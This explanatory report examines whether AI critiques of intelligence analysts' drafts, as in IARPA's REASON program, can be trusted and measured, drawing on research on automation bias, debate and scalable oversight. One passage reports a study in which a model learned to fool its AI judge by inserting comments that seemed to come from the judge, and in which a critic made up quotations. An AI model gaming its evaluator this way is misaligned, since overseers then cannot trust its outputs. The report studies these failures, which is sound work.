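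The questions were hard, and even participants who rejected a wrong suggestion answered correctly only 28.9 percent of the time. An analyst who has spent weeks on a subject should be better able to recognize a bad comment, and can reject it and keep the original draft. The 61 percent figure is therefore more relevant to newcomers to a topic than to veterans.

*From Text to Trust* tested whether written analysis helps people judge an AI's advice. Participants predicted people's incomes and whether offenders would commit another crime, with the help of an AI model's predictions. Some also received an analysis written by a language model, either all at once or step by step. The analysis made no significant difference to their accuracy, overreliance or underreliance.

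This is a caution for REASON, whose comments have to explain why a piece of evidence matters. But the two situations differ in how much a person can check. *Trusting the Tool* summarizes earlier research which found that explanations can increase overreliance, but that they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A comment that a particular cable contradicts the draft's second paragraph meets this condition, because the analyst can read the cable in a few minutes, but checking a comment that the draft misjudges a foreign leader's motives means redoing much of the analysis.

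A 2010 review of studies from aviation, medicine and the military, summarized in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they are under mental strain. REASON is meant for busy analysts, the people most likely to accept its comments unchecked. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of automation bias also appears to depend on accountability, the task and the interface. Analysts may be less prone to it than participants in experiments, because they answer for their reports, while participants usually lose little by being wrong.

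### Warnings in the CIA's journal, and the replies

An article in the CIA's journal raised a different concern in June 2026, that generative AI influences analysis before there is a draft to check, because it can shape how analysts frame a problem and which approaches they consider. The article also warned that analysts under time pressure may accept AI-generated content uncritically, that AI may steer analysts toward mainstream interpretations, and that junior analysts may lose the exchanges with mentors that teach them judgment.

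Software that critiques only finished drafts largely avoids the problem of framing, because the analyst has already chosen the question and the approach. It may do less to protect mentoring, because a junior analyst who can get instant comments might show fewer drafts to a senior colleague. The software's comments won't include what that colleague knows about a particular informant.

In September the journal published *AI and expertise* by William Martin, the pen name of a counterintelligence analyst. Martin describes intelligence itself as delegation. Policymakers can't attend a foreign government's deliberations or watch its missile sites, so they delegate both observation and interpretation to an intelligence service. If so, an analyst who asks an AI to write a judgment is delegating a second time, and the policymaker may not know it. An analyst who asks an AI to criticize a judgment delegates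 much less, as long as the analyst still works out what the evidence means.

To address these worries, the June article recommended teaching analysts about hallucinations, bias and overconfidence in AI, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests helping users form accurate expectations of how a system performs. Such training is sensible, but there appears to be no published evidence that it makes analysts better at rejecting wrong comments.

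Another response is to make sources traceable. The NSA researchers' display does this for individual claims, and the June article proposed that analysts record which parts of a product came from AI and which prompts they had used. Traceability makes checking easier, and the research on explanations suggests that this should help. But the NSA researchers did not report whether analysts who used the display caught more errors, and a record of prompts helps mainly after something has gone wrong.

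The way to reduce overreliance with the most direct experimental support is to have people decide before they see the AI's recommendation. According to *Trusting the Tool*, earlier experiments found that this works. REASON includes this step, since analysts write a draft before they ask for comments. The CIA's planned AI "coworkers" would reverse the order whenever they draft the key judgments first.

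Even with REASON, the protection against overreliance weakens with use. An analyst might ask for comments on a half-written draft, and by the second round of revision the text already reflects the first round of comments. An agency could preserve some of the protection by saving each draft before the first comments appear. Reviewers could then compare the saved and final versions to see how often the comments made a report worse.

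## Can AI criticism of arguments be trusted and measured?

Saved drafts show what an analyst changed after reading an AI's comments, but someone still has to judge whether the changes were improvements. REASON's systems have a similar task, because they must distinguish arguments that are strong from those that only seem strong because they are well or persuasively written. When a bidder asked how the testers would define this difference objectively, IARPA only restated the distinction.

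Research on argument quality offers more exact terms. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen et al., 2024) uses a taxonomy in which an argument is cogent if its premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient for its conclusion, and effective if it persuades its audience. A confident paragraph that infers from a navy's stock of mines that it will close a strait may be effective, but it isn't cogent, because the stock alone is not sufficient for that conclusion.

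### Scoring without an answer key

IARPA looked for a way to measure reasoning before it designed REASON. In a request for information with a December 2021 deadline, it asked for methods, preferably objective ones, that would work on real political or military questions. The methods also had to suit reports that make no forecast and questions whose true answer may never be known. IARPA wanted to know how often raters agree and how a method separates the quality of the reasoning from the quality of the writing.

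A single outcome reveals little about the quality of the reasoning behind a forecast. Suppose a report gives a 70 percent chance that a strait will close, and it stays open. Even if 70 percent was the best estimate the evidence allowed, this would happen three times in ten. Scoring hundreds of forecasts would reveal more, but some reports, such as one explaining why a government moved its troops, contain no forecast to score.

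That leaves human raters, who agree with one another more when they have guidance. In *ReportLogic*, Zhao, Huan and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators which of two AI-written research reports had the better logic. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.37 without guidance, 0.67 when annotators had definitions of eight aspects of logic, and 0.71 when they had a checklist tailored to each pair of reports.

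An AI model wrote the tailored checklists, so some of this last gain may come from annotators following the same hints. The benchmark also grades a report's internal logic but not its factual accuracy, so a report that reasoned carefully from Curveball's fabricated claims could score well.

### The founding experiments

Scalable oversight is research on how people can supervise AI work that they cannot fully check themselves. Much of it is based on the premise that people can find flaws more easily with help, because confirming a flaw takes less effort than discovering it. A programmer may search for a bug all afternoon but recognize it within a minute once a colleague points to the line. If the same is true of intelligence reports, an AI system could usefully criticize reports that it could not write well.

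*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested the premise on summaries of stories and articles. Participants listed every flaw they could find in a summary, and those who also saw eight critiques from a language model found about 50 percent more. Some summaries contained a flaw that the writer had planted to mislead readers. Participants who saw critiques found it 45 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for those who did not.

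The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71 percent of the critiques from assisted participants to be valid, and 73 percent of those from unassisted participants. But assisted participants made more critiques of both kinds. They made 0.96 valid critiques per summary, compared with 0.62 for unassisted participants, which implies about 0.39 and 0.23 invalid ones. An analyst receiving assisted critiques would get more good points but also have more bad ones to reject.

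Two years later, OpenAI researchers trained a model called CriticGPT to find mistakes in computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) reported that, for code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its critiques to those of paid human reviewers in 63 percent of cases. But the AI critics invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments did this less often than the model alone, but more often than reviewers without it. Reviewers who had its comments frequently deleted some but less often added their own, possibly because of automation bias or because the model left little to add.

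Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a real bug, but also more likely to report one that didn't exist. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance but didn't know which setting would help reviewers most. IARPA limits critiques to eight points per report, but no published evidence shows that eight is the right number.

Contractors planted many of the bugs in the code and wrote a description of each. Raters who had these descriptions agreed more about which critique was better. REASON's testers could plant flaws in draft reports to improve agreement among their own raters. But the planted bugs were harder to find and more severe than natural ones, so a critic's score on planted flaws may not carry over to the mistakes analysts make.

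### Debate and the trouble with persuasion

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about science fiction stories that the judges could not read. Software marked each quotation that matched the story's text exactly. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time after a debate, 78 percent after questioning a single AI adviser, and 60 percent with no help. AI judges chose it 76, 54 and 48 percent of the time in the same three conditions.

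The researchers then made the models more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and using the one another model rated most convincing. This made AI judges less accurate when they heard from a single adviser, but more accurate when they heard from two debaters, because the side with the correct answer gained more from the added persuasiveness.

An analyst who reads REASON's comments is closer to the situation with a single adviser, because no opponent argues against the software. The analyst's approval is therefore weak evidence that a comment is good, since a persuasive comment can win approval even if it is wrong. The parallel isn't exact, because Khan and colleagues instructed the single adviser to defend the wrong answer half the time, which no agency would do.

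Later experiments with human judges also favor debate over a single adviser. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared the two on claims about COVID-19 and found that debate led to more accurate judgments. Among participants with mainstream beliefs who were wrong both before and after, a single adviser raised confidence about twice as much as debate did.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used little-known scientific and technical topics and arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while a single adviser made no significant difference. The judges were choosing between two statements, so even after debate they did only somewhat better than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

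### When a single critic helps

Analysts don't have time to run a full debate over every draft, and they may not need to. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved programming and logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed with each solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five model combinations. Removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so one critique provided nearly all the benefit.

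In the three successful combinations, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge did less of its own checking when it had a critique. In one of these, the share of correct verdicts backed by the judge's own checking fell from 67–82 percent to 16–31 percent. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, and all the judges were AI models. But the result suggests that before giving analysts a critic, an agency should test whether it spots errors better than they do. A critic that helps new analysts may not be better than experienced ones.

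The same experiment supports Steven Rieber's case that AI is safer as a critic than as an author. Models solved 60 to 74 percent of the problems but judged solutions correctly 76 to 91 percent of the time. That gap overstates how much better they are at checking, though, because a checker that guesses between "correct" and "incorrect" will often be right, while a guessed solution to a programming problem almost never works. The gap was also large in the two combinations where the critic didn't help.

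A critic's training can make it less trustworthy. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, rewarding it based on the verdicts of a weaker model acting as judge. The model learned to fool the judge, for instance by inserting comments that seemed to come from the judge itself. When the researchers added a critic rewarded for convincing the judge that solutions were wrong, the judge remained reliable for much longer and the solver reached slightly higher accuracy.

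The critic also developed faults. In early trials without a word limit, it won by writing at length. Against a judge the researchers had deliberately weakened, it made up quotations. It also largely stopped acknowledging that correct solutions were correct, even when instructed to, because doing so earned no reward. IARPA's scoring discourages this last fault by counting valid strengths as well as weaknesses. But a developer who trained a critic on analysts' approval would reward any faults the analysts fail to check for.

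### How closely the experiments resemble REASON

| | Who wrote the work | Is there a known answer? | Did anyone try to mislead? | What was measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REASON | An analyst | Often not | Not the analyst, but perhaps a source | Comments and finished reports |
| Saunders and colleagues | AI or a person | Only for planted flaws | Some of the writers | Critiques |
| McAleese and colleagues | AI, sometimes with planted bugs | For known bugs | Contractors who planted bugs | Critiques |
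| Khan and colleagues | AI | Yes | One of two debaters | The judge's answer |
| Carro and colleagues | AI | Yes | One of two debaters | The judge's answer |
| Elasky and colleagues | AI | Yes | No | The judge's verdict |
| Kenton and colleagues | AI | Yes | Not by instruction in the main tests | The solver's and judge's accuracy |

In most of these experiments, someone with no stake in the work judged what an AI had written. An analyst using REASON would be judging criticism of their own draft. They know the sources better than any judge in the experiments, but they have a position to defend. Carro and colleagues found that people who started out less confident gained more from debate. If the same is true of analysts, AI criticism will be least effective at correcting the judgments they are most confident about.

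AI criticism could also make people's judgments more alike, though there is little evidence on AI criticism of human work. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a trial in which four people received an AI critique of a conference paper. They rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are too few to establish this effect, but if it is real, an agency that gives every analyst the same AI critic could lose some of the disagreement that exposes weak judgments.

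The lack of a known answer matters more for REASON's comments on reasoning than for its search for evidence. For comparison, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that checks court case files against fixed legal requirements and cites the relevant passages. It reduced reviewers' errors by up to 62 percent and their time by up to 34 percent on requirements that took a long document search. There is a definite answer to whether a file contains a required document, but there may not be one to an intelligence question such as whether a leader is bluffing.

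Debate research points to the same conclusion. Elasky and colleagues note that debate helps less when judges can read the source text themselves, which suggests that some of the gain comes from revealing evidence rather than from better reasoning about it.

Analysts don't deliberately hide flaws in their drafts, which should make a critic's work easier, but their sources might try to deceive them. If a foreign intelligence service plants a false document, a critic could recommend it as important evidence against a correct judgment. None of these experiments tested for that.

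They also stopped short of grading finished reports, as REASON's final exam would. A judge's choice between two answers is a much simpler outcome.

### Can AI grade the feedback?

Human raters are slow and expensive, so developers often use AI models as graders. In 2024, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 agreed moderately well with experts on the quality of short arguments. However, small changes to the prompt, such as asking for a justification, could noticeably change the scores.

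Newer models still have trouble judging long reports. Zhao and colleagues had 16 models pick the better of two reports and compared their choices with those of human annotators. They counted a model as agreeing only if it picked the same winner when the two reports swapped places. Agreement ranged from 34 to 74 percent, depending on the model and the set of reports. A grader the researchers trained for the task reached 73 to 75 percent.

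The researchers also tried to fool the graders. Making a report longer without changing its logic fooled them most reliably. When the researchers damaged the link between evidence and conclusion, OpenAI's o3, a model built for extended reasoning, was unusually likely to prefer the damaged version. The researchers suspect that o3 filled in the missing step itself. This is a serious fault in a grader for REASON, because a critic of reasoning should find missing steps.

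Elasky and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that AI graders tend to favor their own output, so an agency that used one model to write and grade comments might get scores that are too high. Showing a grader both sides of a question may not correct its mistakes either. In one of Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. AI grading is most defensible for narrow checks, such as whether a quotation matches its source, with human raters checking a sample of the rest.

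### Scoring one comment in three ways

Breaking an argument into parts makes it easier to see what a grader should check. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that separates a claim from its grounds (the evidence for it) and its warrant (the often unstated rule that makes the evidence relevant). The AI can propose changes, but only a person can accept them. The researchers describe a use in intelligence, but the four experts who tried the tool worked in other fields.

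Arguments often leave steps unstated. In *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) used software to reconstruct 3,175 arguments and found that about 41 percent of the premises were implicit. Training models on these reconstructions improved their results on seven critical-thinking tasks, so it may also produce better AI critics.

Suppose a draft states that a country is very likely to close the strait because its navy has practiced laying mines. An AI critic comments, clearly and confidently, that the ability to close a strait doesn't show an intention to do so. It adds that the government wants to keep the strait open and cites a trade ministry report, which is real but concerns harbor fees on another coast. The comment correctly faults the draft's warrant but supports its own claim with irrelevant grounds.

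Analysts rating the comment for persuasiveness might give it six out of seven, because it is well written and the gap it names is real. A rater who checks correctness would mark the criticism valid and the evidence irrelevant. If raters can give only one mark for the whole comment, the result depends on whether they consider the criticism or the evidence more important.

The effect on the report depends on the analyst:

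- Ana accepts the criticism, ignores the harbor report and looks for evidence of intent. She finds that the country exports its oil through the strait, and changes "very likely" to "likely".
- Ben makes the same change but cites the harbor report. His judgment is better supported by the facts than before, but his report now misuses a source.
- Carla opens the harbor report, sees that it is irrelevant and dismisses the whole comment. Her draft keeps its original flaw, even though she checked the source.

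A test that scored only the final judgment would give the comment full credit for Ben's revision, including the part that was wrong. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) describes a method for training AI models that avoids this by keeping a critique only if it leads to a correct answer and passes a separate check that it is relevant and useful. REASON's testers could likewise score the criticism and the evidence separately, then record what each analyst did with them. They would still have no answer key for the word "likely", so raters would have to decide whether it fits the evidence better than "very likely" did.
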